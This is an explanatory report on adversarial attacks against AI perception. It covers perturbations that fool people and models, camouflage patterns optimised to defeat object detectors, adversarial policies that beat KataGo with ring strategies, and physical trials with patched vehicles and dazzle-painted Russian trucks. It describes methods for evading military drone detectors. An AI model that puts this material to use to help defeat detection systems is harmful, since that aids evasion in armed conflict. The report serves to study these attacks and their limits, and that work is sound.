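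A perturbation of size 30 would move each value by about 20 of 255 levels if it were spread evenly over the picture. But the limit applies only to the total, so the attack can concentrate the changes where they matter. If it changed only a tenth of the values, it could move each of them by about 62 levels, which is enough to draw or erase visible parts of an animal.

People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. When the perturbation was meant to produce any wrong answer, about 90% of their answers did not match the original animal. When it was meant to produce a particular answer, they gave that answer 60% of the time, while guessing would give 11%. The content of the change mattered more than its size, since perturbations of the same size from an ordinary model had little effect, and blending in a photograph of the desired animal, up to the same limit,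 also had little effect.

The difference probably comes from the faint cues that ordinary models use and people don't. Adversarial training discourages models from using them. To change the answer of a model trained this way, an attacker has to alter more robust features, such as the outline of an ear or the texture of fur, which people also use. In effect, Gaziv and colleagues carried out a black-box attack on people, with the trained model as a substitute for the brain. The substitute was imperfect, since people were typically disrupted as often as a similar model only when the perturbation was about twice as large.

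### What counts as being fooled?

If a perturbation has given a dog the features of a frog, a person who answers "frog" may be describing the picture correctly. Experiments of this kind count an answer as wrong if it differs from the original photograph's label. Elsayed and colleagues could defend that rule because their perturbations misled people only at a glance, and people with enough time still saw the original object. The rule is harder to defend for Gaziv and colleagues' pictures. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people's answers changed, which suggests that the pictures themselves had come to look like something else.

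*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes attacks on a defence that combines a model's answers at several image resolutions. The attacks changed no pixel value by more than 8 levels. One made the model label a house as a road, and another made it label the sea as a mountain. When Fort showed both pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels, the audience mostly gave the same answers as the model. Fort argues that such cases shouldn't automatically count as failures of the model. This is an anecdote about two pictures from one of the defence's inventors, but it illustrates how a standard test can record an error where people would give the same answer.

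On a battlefield, the correct answer depends on what an object is, even if it looks like something else. If an army paints a tank so well that everyone reports a bus, everyone is wrong. A perturbation that changes how an object really looks would therefore be useful to an attacker in the field. But the laboratory perturbations altered whole image files, including the background, and were not limited by lighting, viewing angle or the shape of a vehicle, so a 60% success rate on a screen is not evidence that paint could do the same.

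### Robust models still disagree with people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether adversarially trained models see much as people do, as these results might suggest. They used an image generator, a network that turns lists of numbers into photograph-like pictures, to search for pictures that one model confidently put in one class and another model put in a different class. For example, one model might classify a picture as a container ship and the other as a military plane. They made 1,008 of these pictures, using four adversarially trained models and eight classes. Each picture was shown to ten of the sixty participants, who chose between the two classes with no time limit.

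Each of the four models matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to set it against another model, which is no better than chance. By contrast, the majority choice of the other nine people who saw a picture predicted an individual's answer with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The models stayed near 50% even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

Part of this result follows from how the pictures were chosen. The two models behind each picture gave opposite answers, so every human answer matched exactly one of them, and the average score of the four models had to be 50%. But one model could have scored well above the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who categorised pictures as one of the models did, but with some human inconsistency, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%. In the real data, no model scored well above the rest, so none of the four separated these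 classes where people do.

The scores don't show how often the models disagree with people about ordinary photographs, because the search was for unusual pictures, and a drone may record few images like them. The pictures also had no original object and so no correct answer, which means the experiment could measure whether observers agreed but not which of them was wrong.

Seventeen other adversarially trained models provide a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people on 67.3% of the pictures, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. This gap of 14 percentage points may be larger than it would be on ordinary photographs, because the pictures were still ones on which similar models disagree. Among the seventeen, the models that best resisted attacks agreed with people no more often than the rest.

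Both findings can be true. An image change that shifts an adversarially trained model's answers often shifts people's answers in the same direction, but models and people can still disagree about where the boundary between "ship" and "plane" lies. Training directly constrained these models' answers only for images very close to real photographs, within 4 brightness levels per pixel value.

An image made to defeat one model can't be counted on to mislead a person, and it may not even mislead other models. When the four models judged images aimed at the other models, their agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of the mismatch was therefore specific to the model under attack. People may have individual weaknesses of the same kind, but this is hard to test because an experimenter can't run the same search directly on a person.

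### Camouflage for two observers

A soldier's uniform can fool both people and a machine detector without causing the same error in each. Its colours can match the surroundings, which makes the soldier harder for people to see, while a computed arrangement of those colours disrupts the detector. The two aims can conflict, because a search for disruptive patterns that can use any colour tends to produce bright ones that people notice at once. Excluding bright colours may weaken the effect on the detector.

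One solution is to penalise patterns that look out of place. *VFACamou* describes a search that minimises

$$L_{total} = L_{det} + \lambda L_{nat}$$

*L*<sub>det</sub> is high when the detector still finds the person. *L*<sub>nat</sub> is high when the pattern differs from common military colours, such as jungle green or desert yellow, or has too much or too little local contrast. The weight λ sets how much success against the detector the designer gives up for a more natural look.

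Designers can also fix the colours in advance. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, scatters 256 points over the fabric and gives each a colour from a printable palette. Every spot on the fabric takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces the angular patches of traditional splinter camouflage. The search can only move the points. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), partly from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, builds clothing patterns from small tiles in camouflage colours, and its search adjusts both the tiles and their arrangement.

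| Design | Effect on detectors in digital tests | How the designers assessed visibility to people |
|---|---|---|
| *VFACamou* | 40–96% success, depending on the detector | Colour-similarity score: 75% with the penalty, 64% without |
| Wang and colleagues | 86% success on average | By appearance, with no score or human test in the main paper |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | Average precision cut from 0.59–0.70 to 0.26–0.29 | Not tested; the paper calls for controlled studies |

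The figures in the middle column aren't directly comparable. A success rate is how often the detector misses the wearer at a given confidence threshold, while average precision combines results over many thresholds. The designs were also tested on different detectors and in different scenes.

The designers of the tile and Voronoi patterns also tested random patterns of the same general kind. YOLOv5, a detector from 2020, missed people in random camouflage 12.8% of the time and people in the optimised tiles 97.5% of the time. The starting values of 0.59 to 0.70 for the Voronoi patterns also come from random arrangements in the same colours. The computed arrangement therefore causes most of the detector's failures. If people's ability to spot a soldier depends mainly on the colours, a designer can add an attack on the detector with little loss of concealment. But the arrangement also affects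 people, because it can break up the body's outline, and the designers did not account for that in either search.

Limiting the colours doesn't seem to weaken the attack much. When Wang and colleagues repeated an earlier pattern over a whole outfit, it fooled YOLOv5 96.9% of the time, almost the same rate as their tiles, though it was not designed to look natural. A natural-looking pattern from 2023 succeeded 73.6% of the time. So the conflict between looking natural and fooling a detector may have been partly a limitation of older search methods. Other designers have restricted patterns to colours close to those of NATO camouflage netting. These patterns can still make a detector miss an object, detect it with less confidence, or report many false objects with low confidence.

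A restricted palette makes a pattern less adaptable. Replacing the colours of a finished Voronoi pattern with another palette removed most of its effect on the detector, so an army would have to compute a new pattern for the desert rather than reprint its woodland one in desert colours. Even a single colour could be changed only within limits. Fading and mud could therefore be a problem, but the Voronoi tests were entirely digital and can't settle this.

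The tile pattern worked best against the detector at close range, where a human observer is least likely to overlook the wearer. In digital tests, it hid its wearer 95.9% of the time at 3 metres but 60.8% at 9 metres. Random camouflage improved with distance, from 16.8% to 32.2%, so the computed pattern's advantage shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. The effect depends on how many pixels the person fills, so a zoom lens can make up for distance. *VFACamou* has a similar limitation with viewing angle, because its search assumed a camera only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. The search did not cover the view from a drone looking steeply down, although the designers did film the printed clothing from a drone.

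### Does looking natural mean going unnoticed?

A colour-similarity score measures how closely a pattern's colours match a reference, but doesn't account for shadow, movement or the outline of a body. Asking people to rate how natural the clothing looks wouldn't show how easily people would notice it, because the raters would already be looking at it. A plain grey coat looks natural but is easy to see against snow, and a strange blotchy pattern might be hard to find among dead leaves.

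The right measure depends on what the wearer is trying to avoid. On a city street, where everyone can see the wearer, the aim is to avoid suspicion, and a naturalness rating is a reasonable test of that. A soldier in a wood needs to avoid being noticed, which only a search task can measure.

Van der Burg's group found that, with ordinary camouflage, a small detector was generally less confident about the soldiers that people took longer to find. A detector would be a less reliable stand-in for human observers if designers used it to test adversarial patterns. These patterns are computed to lower the detector's confidence by any available means, including ones that have no effect on people, so its score would overstate how well they work on people.

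A proper test would show people scenes with and without a soldier, at realistic distances, and record misses, false alarms and search times. The soldier would wear either the computed pattern or a random one in the same colours. The experimenters would need the empty scenes to tell whether people were seeing the soldier better or just reporting one more readily. They would also need many trials, because people rarely miss a soldier in a photograph, as Van der Burg's group found. If people found the soldier in the computed pattern no faster and no more often than in the random one, the pattern designed to attack the detector would also hide the soldier from people at least as well as the random one.

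## Can an adversary make rare machine errors frequent and targeted?

An error that a detector makes once in a hundred ordinary pictures becomes a serious military weakness if an adversary can cause it at will. The argument that an adversary can do this depends on four claims: every classifier makes some errors, an adversary can find inputs that cause them, the adversary can reproduce those inputs on real targets, and every copy of the model will make the same mistake. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an error may exist that nobody can find, and an adversary may find one that works only once.

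### How close is the nearest error?

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) linked classifiers' errors on randomly noisy pictures to the errors an attacker can cause with a tiny change. Suppose we start with a picture that a classifier labels correctly and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy versions wrong. Suppose also that a flat surface, at distance *d* from the clean picture, separates the pictures the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong.

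Most of the noise moves the picture sideways, parallel to this surface. Only the part that points straight at the surface can cause an error. That part is a single number, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ however many pixels the picture has. The error rate μ is the chance that this number exceeds *d*:

$$\mu = 1 - \Phi(d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

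Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. For an error rate of 1%, the distance *d* to the nearest error is 2.33σ. The noise typically has a length of σ√*n* for a picture with *n* values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its noise is about 388σ long. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error every time with a change about 1/167 as long as the noise, which causes an error only 1% of the time.

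Making the classifier more accurate helps little. Even if it misclassified only one noisy version in a billion, the nearest error would be 6σ from the original picture, 65 times closer than a typical noisy version.

Ford and colleagues tested the assumption of a flat surface on real networks. For most test pictures, the nearest error that a search could find was about as far away as it would be if the surface were flat. Adversarial training moved the errors somewhat farther away than predicted. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", with noise of length 31.4. If the surface were flat, the nearest "miniature poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label would do, it found an error at 0.024. Choosing the wrong label therefore required a change that was about eight times as large,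 though still tiny.

Ford and colleagues also give a result that assumes nothing about the shape of the surface. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy versions wrong, at least half of all the noisy versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat surface keeps errors as far away as possible. But the bound applies to distances from the noisy pictures, not from the clean one.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a theorem about any classifier that sorts all possible images of *n* by *n* pixels into classes. It applies to every class that contains no more than half of those images, so at most one class can escape it. For any positive number *c*,

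$$\text{share of the class that withstands every change to } cn + 2 \text{ pixels} \;<\; 2e^{-2c^2}$$

With *n* = 224 and *c* = 1.63, fewer than 1% of the images in a class can withstand every possible change to 367 of their 50,176 pixels. The proof treats images that differ in a single value as neighbours. There are so many ways to leave a class that nearly all its images are close to images outside it.

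The theorem is very general, but its use to an attacker is limited. Nearly all possible images look like television static, so every photograph ever taken could belong to the exceptional 1%. The altered pixels can take any value, so they may be conspicuous. The theorem also doesn't establish which label the altered image will get or provide a way to find the change.

### Searching a person for errors

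Dai and Gifford apply their theorem to people by imagining someone in a room who labels each image on a screen or leaves it unlabelled. If an image comes up again, a record supplies the earlier answer. This arrangement is a classifier, so the theorem covers it. As an illustration, they overlay a thin line drawing of a parachute on a photograph and on static. The drawing changes a small share of the pixels, and people see a parachute.

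But someone who sees that parachute has made no mistake. The theorem counts every change of answer, even when the new answer is correct. Ford and colleagues' result for noisy pictures also covers people in principle, but it depends on the viewer's error rate, and a person may make almost no errors at noise levels that confuse a network.

Even if people do have errors close to ordinary pictures, an attacker would struggle to find them. Suppose an attacker without access to gradients slightly changes each of a picture's 150,528 values in turn to see how the answer changes. For a single step of the search, this would take two and a half minutes with a model that processes 1,000 pictures a second, but 42 hours with a person who judges one a second. The person would also give a label instead of a finely graded score, get tired, and remember earlier pictures. People are therefore protected partly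 because they are slow and inconsistent to query, regardless of how good their vision is. An attacker can avoid this problem by searching a model that resembles human vision, as Gaziv and colleagues did, but this works only to the extent that the model matches human vision.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a demanding test of whether an adversary can find errors in a very capable machine. Two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. An attacker has to win by legal moves and can't alter pixels or insert false data. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any person, chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

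Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the attacker, to beat KataGo by playing many games against a fixed copy of it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. It first found a way to make KataGo, playing without search, pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule, the attacker lost 1,000 out of 1,000 games.

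They then trained an attacker against the corrected program, and it found a different weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

At 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. When KataGo used 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker didn't learn to play Go well, and human amateurs could beat it.

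From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from positions containing such rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but further training against the new networks made it work again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which uses self-attention. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker won.

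| Version of the program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, practice on positions from newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

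The defences did make attacks harder, and so did letting the defending programs search more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 search steps. Against the program that had gone through nine rounds of training, a separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 steps but 4% at 4,096.

Most of the new attacks still relied on rings, with changes in size, position or the stones inside. People find these variants similar and about equally easy to counter. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it trained on, but not a rule that covered the others. One attacker used no rings and instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. This attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 steps.

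KataGo has since become stronger. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that he had a two-stone head start and that KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He won the deciding game by playing steadily for territory. KataGo has also moved to a transformer design, which misreads complicated fights less often, according to the Go analysis service AI Sensei. There doesn't seem to be a published test of the new network against ring attacks. The older vision transformer's losses suggest that the new design may not have solved the problem, although that program was weaker than KataGo.

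### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

An attacker also needs an error that repeats. An observer with an average error rate of 1% might have a 1% chance of misjudging any picture, or might always misjudge one picture in a hundred and never any other. Ordinary testing gives both kinds of observer the same score. The second is much easier to exploit, because the attacker only has to find one of the misjudged pictures and keep using it. Image classifiers and detectors are usually of the second kind, since the same file normally gets the same answer every time. In the field, the error must also persist when the view changes.

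Language models that also accept images are less predictable, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

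Some of this gap is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gives four right answers in a row only 88.5% of the time. A user who sees one correct answer may wrongly conclude that the model is reliable. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text, which matters for using such models to check images.

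The exam measures ordinary reliability, and nobody computed its pictures to deceive a model. But its designers did search for failures, keeping an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They found 321 such questions without using any model's gradients, so a patient person can find errors by trial. Turning an error into a dependable attack is harder. None of the five best models failed every attempt at any group of questions, so an attack that reused one of these groups would often not have worked.

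### What a chosen error does to the total

Suppose a detector errs on 1% of ordinary targets, and an enemy treats half of its vehicles with a pattern that succeeds 60% of the time. If *q* is the share of targets treated, *a* the attack success rate and *e* the ordinary error rate, the total error rate is

$$E = (1 - q)\,e + q\,a = 0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 30.5\%$$

Errors have become about 30 times as common, and nearly all of them occur on vehicles the enemy chose. Halving the detector's ordinary error rate would only reduce the total from 30.5% to 30.25%, whereas halving the attack success rate would reduce it to 15.5%. Improving accuracy on ordinary pictures may therefore barely help the army that uses the detector.

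The 60% is only an illustration. If the enemy treated only one vehicle in twenty, the total would be about 4%, but those vehicles could be its missile launchers.

### Five copies or five observers

An army might hope to protect itself by having several observers vote. If it uses five copies of one model and gives them the same picture, the vote adds nothing. A pattern that fools one copy 20% of the time fools all five in the same 20% of cases, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time. With five independent observers, each fooled 20% of the time, the enemy needs to fool at least three:

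$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{5-k} = 5.8\%$$

In both cases, one observer in five is fooled on average. The independent observers do better because their mistakes rarely coincide. All five would be wrong together only about 0.03% of the time.

Real people share training, briefings and habits of perception, so their errors are not independent, and 5.8% is a best case for a human panel. If all five observers were right or wrong together in half of all cases, and judged independently in the rest, the majority would be wrong about 12.9% of the time. The errors of five copies of a model would also be less alike if each copy saw the target from a different angle. An army could make errors within either group more independent by using different sensors or different kinds of model.

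Voting also stops helping when a deception fools most observers. If it fools each of five independent observers 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Twenty of the 24 radiologists in the gorilla experiment missed the gorilla, so most panels drawn from them would have missed it.

Drones that run the same software also share its errors, so an attacker who discovers one error can reuse it against all of them, as with a backdoor. A single deception can also mislead many people who share a belief, as the invented army opposite Calais did.

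### Hidden models, imperfect transfer and updates

KataGo was unusually easy to attack because anyone can download it and run it as often as they like. An enemy can't repeat that search on a secret military detector without being able to query it. The enemy may also never learn whether a pattern painted on a truck worked, since a drone that flies past may have missed the truck or may have been sent to find something else.

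Attacks developed against one program also tend to work less well against another. The attacker trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. But it kept predicting its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. A Go expert on the research team studied its games, learned the ring strategy and played it by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people have used the strategy against several more programs, including FineArt, which isn't publicly available.

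The exact attack barely transferred, but the idea behind it did. Similarly, an army might learn which shapes or textures cause errors in an open-source detector and adapt them for use against a secret one. This wouldn't work if the errors were specific to the open-source detector.

Updates can defeat even an attack that the developer doesn't understand. According to the trade publication UAS Vision, Project Maven's team refined its algorithm six times in about eight days during its first deployment, in late 2017. An enemy that has just repainted its vehicles can't respond at that pace. Tseng and colleagues found that defending KataGo against any fixed attack took little computing power, and over their nine rounds of training the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. In the earlier experiment, it took the equivalent of 1,155 days on a single high-end graphics processor to revive the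 ring attack after KataGo was retrained.

These figures favour a defender who knows about the attack. KataGo's developer could see every game it lost and add the losing positions to its training. An army usually has no record of the trucks its detector misses, so its next update may leave the weakness in place. An update that does change the detector's behaviour will often stop a finely tuned pattern from working, but the KataGo attackers needed only fairly small adjustments to their strategy after each retraining.

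### Ordinary errors are often not rare

Many machines have error rates above the 1% used in these calculations. Even without an adversary, image classifiers can do much worse in bad conditions. Ford and colleagues trained a classifier on noisy versions of small photographs, and it still misclassified 22.5% of new ones at the same noise level. Adversarial training can reduce accuracy in some conditions. On photographs with severely reduced contrast, an adversarially trained classifier was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. An army that trained its detector only to resist computed patterns might make it less accurate in haze.

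Published figures for military software are few and old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that Maven was about 80% accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week after its first combat trials began. In test results published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The two figures for Maven come from different tests, so they don't show that it got worse. AI vision has improved a lot since then, and newer results for Maven don't seem to be public.

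The 2024 comparison suggests that analysts were then more accurate than the machine on ordinary targets, but still wrong about one time in six. It doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so it can't show whether the analysts were better at telling targets apart or used a more suitable threshold. It also leaves out speed, which is Maven's main advantage.

An attacker has less to gain when a detector already makes many errors. If it misses 40% of targets, treating half of them with a pattern that succeeds 60% of the time raises the overall miss rate from 40% to 50%. With the 1% detector, the same pattern raised it by almost 30 percentage points. Operators of the weaker machine would also have learned not to trust it. The pattern could still be worth using, because the enemy can paint it on the two launchers it most wants to keep, whereas ordinary misses depend on which vehicles happen to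 be hard to see.

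## How well have these tricks worked outside the laboratory?

Most success rates for patterns that fool detectors come from tests on computer images. A pattern that worked 60% of the time in the field would be worth painting on a missile launcher, but checking this requires printing the pattern at full size, fixing it to a vehicle and filming it from the distance at which an enemy would look. A few research groups have done this. Armies have also used such tricks in war, but have not published how often they worked.

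### RAND's Jeep in the desert

RAND, an American policy research organisation, investigated whether an enemy could realistically hide a valuable vehicle from US military AI. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined a force that searches with cameras, radar and intercepted radio signals. Software screens all three, and people review only what it flags.

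They first measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the model. They trained a classifier to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same small photographs that Ilyas's group used, and attacked it with the single-step gradient method. An attacker who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy to 8%. One who had to guess its design and gather different training pictures still cut it to 18%. Not knowing the model therefore weakened the attack only a little, but these were digital attacks on whole images.

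The physical test went very differently. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They used four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the others were trained further on satellite images, aerial photographs or footage from a low-flying drone. The researchers had full access to each version when they computed patches against it.

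On screen, the larger patches cut average precision from 0.45 to 0.00 for the aerial-photograph model and from 0.71 to 0.02 for the drone-footage model. Random patches of the same size cut the aerial-photograph model's precision to 0.27 and had no effect on the drone-footage model. The researchers then printed patches on sheets up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

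Zhang and colleagues describe the same trial a little more favourably to the attacker. From about 100 feet, patches made two of the models report the Jeep as two objects, though both models still detected it. The effect disappeared at greater heights.

The printed patches worked at close range. When the researchers photographed them with a phone, the detector reported many objects that weren't there. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage worked too. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the problem was scale. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres across on the ground. The printed version was about one-fortieth as wide and would span only four pixels in such an image. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding something from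 a distant aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field, which would make the method unusable for anything that moves.

The trial is good evidence that a patch can work on a screen and fail on a roof, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. The researchers tried only one attack method, and they computed nearly all the patches without averaging over changes of view, as Athalye's group had done for its turtle. The one patch they averaged over different sizes did no better. The method also produced patches that attract false detections, so a patch that worked on the roof would have drawn attention to the Jeep.

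Another test found similar problems with the same method. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares digital and printed patches from two methods, including the one RAND used. It reports that two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, had average confidence of 0.96 and 0.98 without a patch. Digital patches lowered these figures to 0.55 and 0.77, but printed ones lowered them only to 0.88 and 0.93.

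Zhang and colleagues add that video gives the defender many chances to spot a vehicle. If a pattern hides the vehicle in 99% of frames, a camera running at 30 frames a second will still catch it once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they consider enough to track it. This may be too optimistic, because neighbouring frames look nearly alike, so a pattern that works on one will usually work on the next. The detections would tend to cluster, perhaps when the vehicle turns, with long gaps in between.

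### Patches and wraps on real cars

Some printed patches have worked from the air. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report results for cars filmed from a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. Their roof patch was slightly smaller than RAND's largest, so size can't explain the difference in results. They searched for a patch that would lower the detector's confidence in the car under changes in scale, angle and light. Their cameras were also closer than RAND's drone usually was. Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new.

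At 40 metres, the roof patch reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, whether the car was in sun or shade, parked or moving. At 60 metres, confidence fell to between 21% and 75% of normal. If the detector's normal confidence for a car is 0.9 and its threshold is 0.5, it would miss the car at 34% of normal but still detect it at 75%.

Woo and Lee also describe patterned strips laid on the ground around the car. In digital tests, these lowered the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. Outdoors, the strips were less effective than the patch, probably because small errors in placement matter more when the pattern isn't attached to the car. The attacker in these tests had full access to the detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018.

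Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a Peugeot 307 in printed film and photographed it outdoors from all sides, at two distances and from a roof about two storeys up. The pattern came from a search for one that would fool YOLOv3, using a 3D model of a different car, so they had to stretch it to fit the Peugeot. They also had to enlarge it from a version made for a 1:24 toy. The table shows how often six other detectors missed the car.

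| Detector | Missed without the wrap | Missed with the wrap |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| YOLO11 | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| RT-DETR | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6% | 10.4% |
| SSD | 14.1% | 12.7% |

The wrap worked best on YOLOv5 and less well on each newer YOLO version. Even YOLOv5 found the wrapped car in 83% of pictures. The camouflage raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 31 percentage points in simulation, from 29% to 60%, but by only 13 points on the real car. Two detectors missed the wrapped car less often than the plain one. The researchers took the two sets of pictures about a week apart, so differences of two or three points could come from the light or the camera position.

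In 200 more pictures taken between late afternoon and twilight, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car only 7.6% of the time. Di and colleagues think the camera lost the pattern's fine detail in dim light, so the detector had to rely on the car's outline, wheels and windows.

An attacker may have more success against a drone camera pointing straight down, because it captures mostly the car's roof and little of its wheels or windows. In 26 drone pictures, detectors gave the car labels such as "snowboard", "bottle" and "cell phone". But Di and colleagues give no success rate for these pictures and no matching results for the plain car. The detectors were trained on everyday photographs, which seldom show cars from above, so they might have mislabelled the plain car too.

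A pattern can fail against a different detector even in digital tests. Quaranta (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, a thesis on hiding drones, found that patches from earlier research had limited effect on YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10. Patterns computed against those detectors and repeated over the whole surface worked better.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) offers contrary evidence. Patches computed against two detectors at once also substantially weakened other detectors, and they kept high success rates after printing. However, one of the two physical tests consisted of printing whole pictures that already contained the patch and photographing the prints. This test shows that the patch can still work after being printed and photographed, but not that it would work on a distant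 vehicle in poor weather.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

People can also get past a detector without computing anything. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts a story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Its engineers collected training data by having Marines walk around in front of the system for six days. On the seventh day, they challenged eight Marines to touch the system's robot undetected.

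According to Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, the system detected none of the Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two moved under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him. The system had learned what a walking person looks like, and the Marines were well placed to guess what it hadn't learned because they had supplied its training data. Few human sentries would have missed them.

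This is one official's recollection of a single day with an early system. Eight people is also a small sample. A detector that normally caught 30% of such approaches would miss all eight about one time in 17. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do by 2023. The test is still useful as an example of how quickly people can find a gap in a model when they know what it was trained on and can try anything they like.

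### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted with bold white patterns began to appear online. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the truck, including its wheels and tyres. The patterns resembled the dazzle paint used on ships in the First World War, but they were probably meant to deceive software.

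Ukraine stepped up its drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, using drones such as the American-made Hornet, which costs about $6,000. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, an operator can choose an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. Ukraine says a person always authorises the strike.

Todd Humphreys, the engineer who built the early GPS spoofer, told RFE/RL that dazzle paint makes a truck look unlike the images a classifier was trained on. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, gave another reason the paint might work. Armies want a narrow classifier, because one trained on military buses shouldn't also report school buses. This narrowness protects civilians, but it also makes the classifier more likely to reject a military truck that looks strange.

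The paint could affect a drone at two stages. While the drone is searching, stripes may stop its software from flagging the truck, which Newdick thinks is their main purpose. A Russian blogger instead mentioned the Hornet's final approach, when software keeps the drone on its target. Stripes seem less likely to help then, because the software already has a target and only has to tell it apart from the road, which a bold pattern might make easier.

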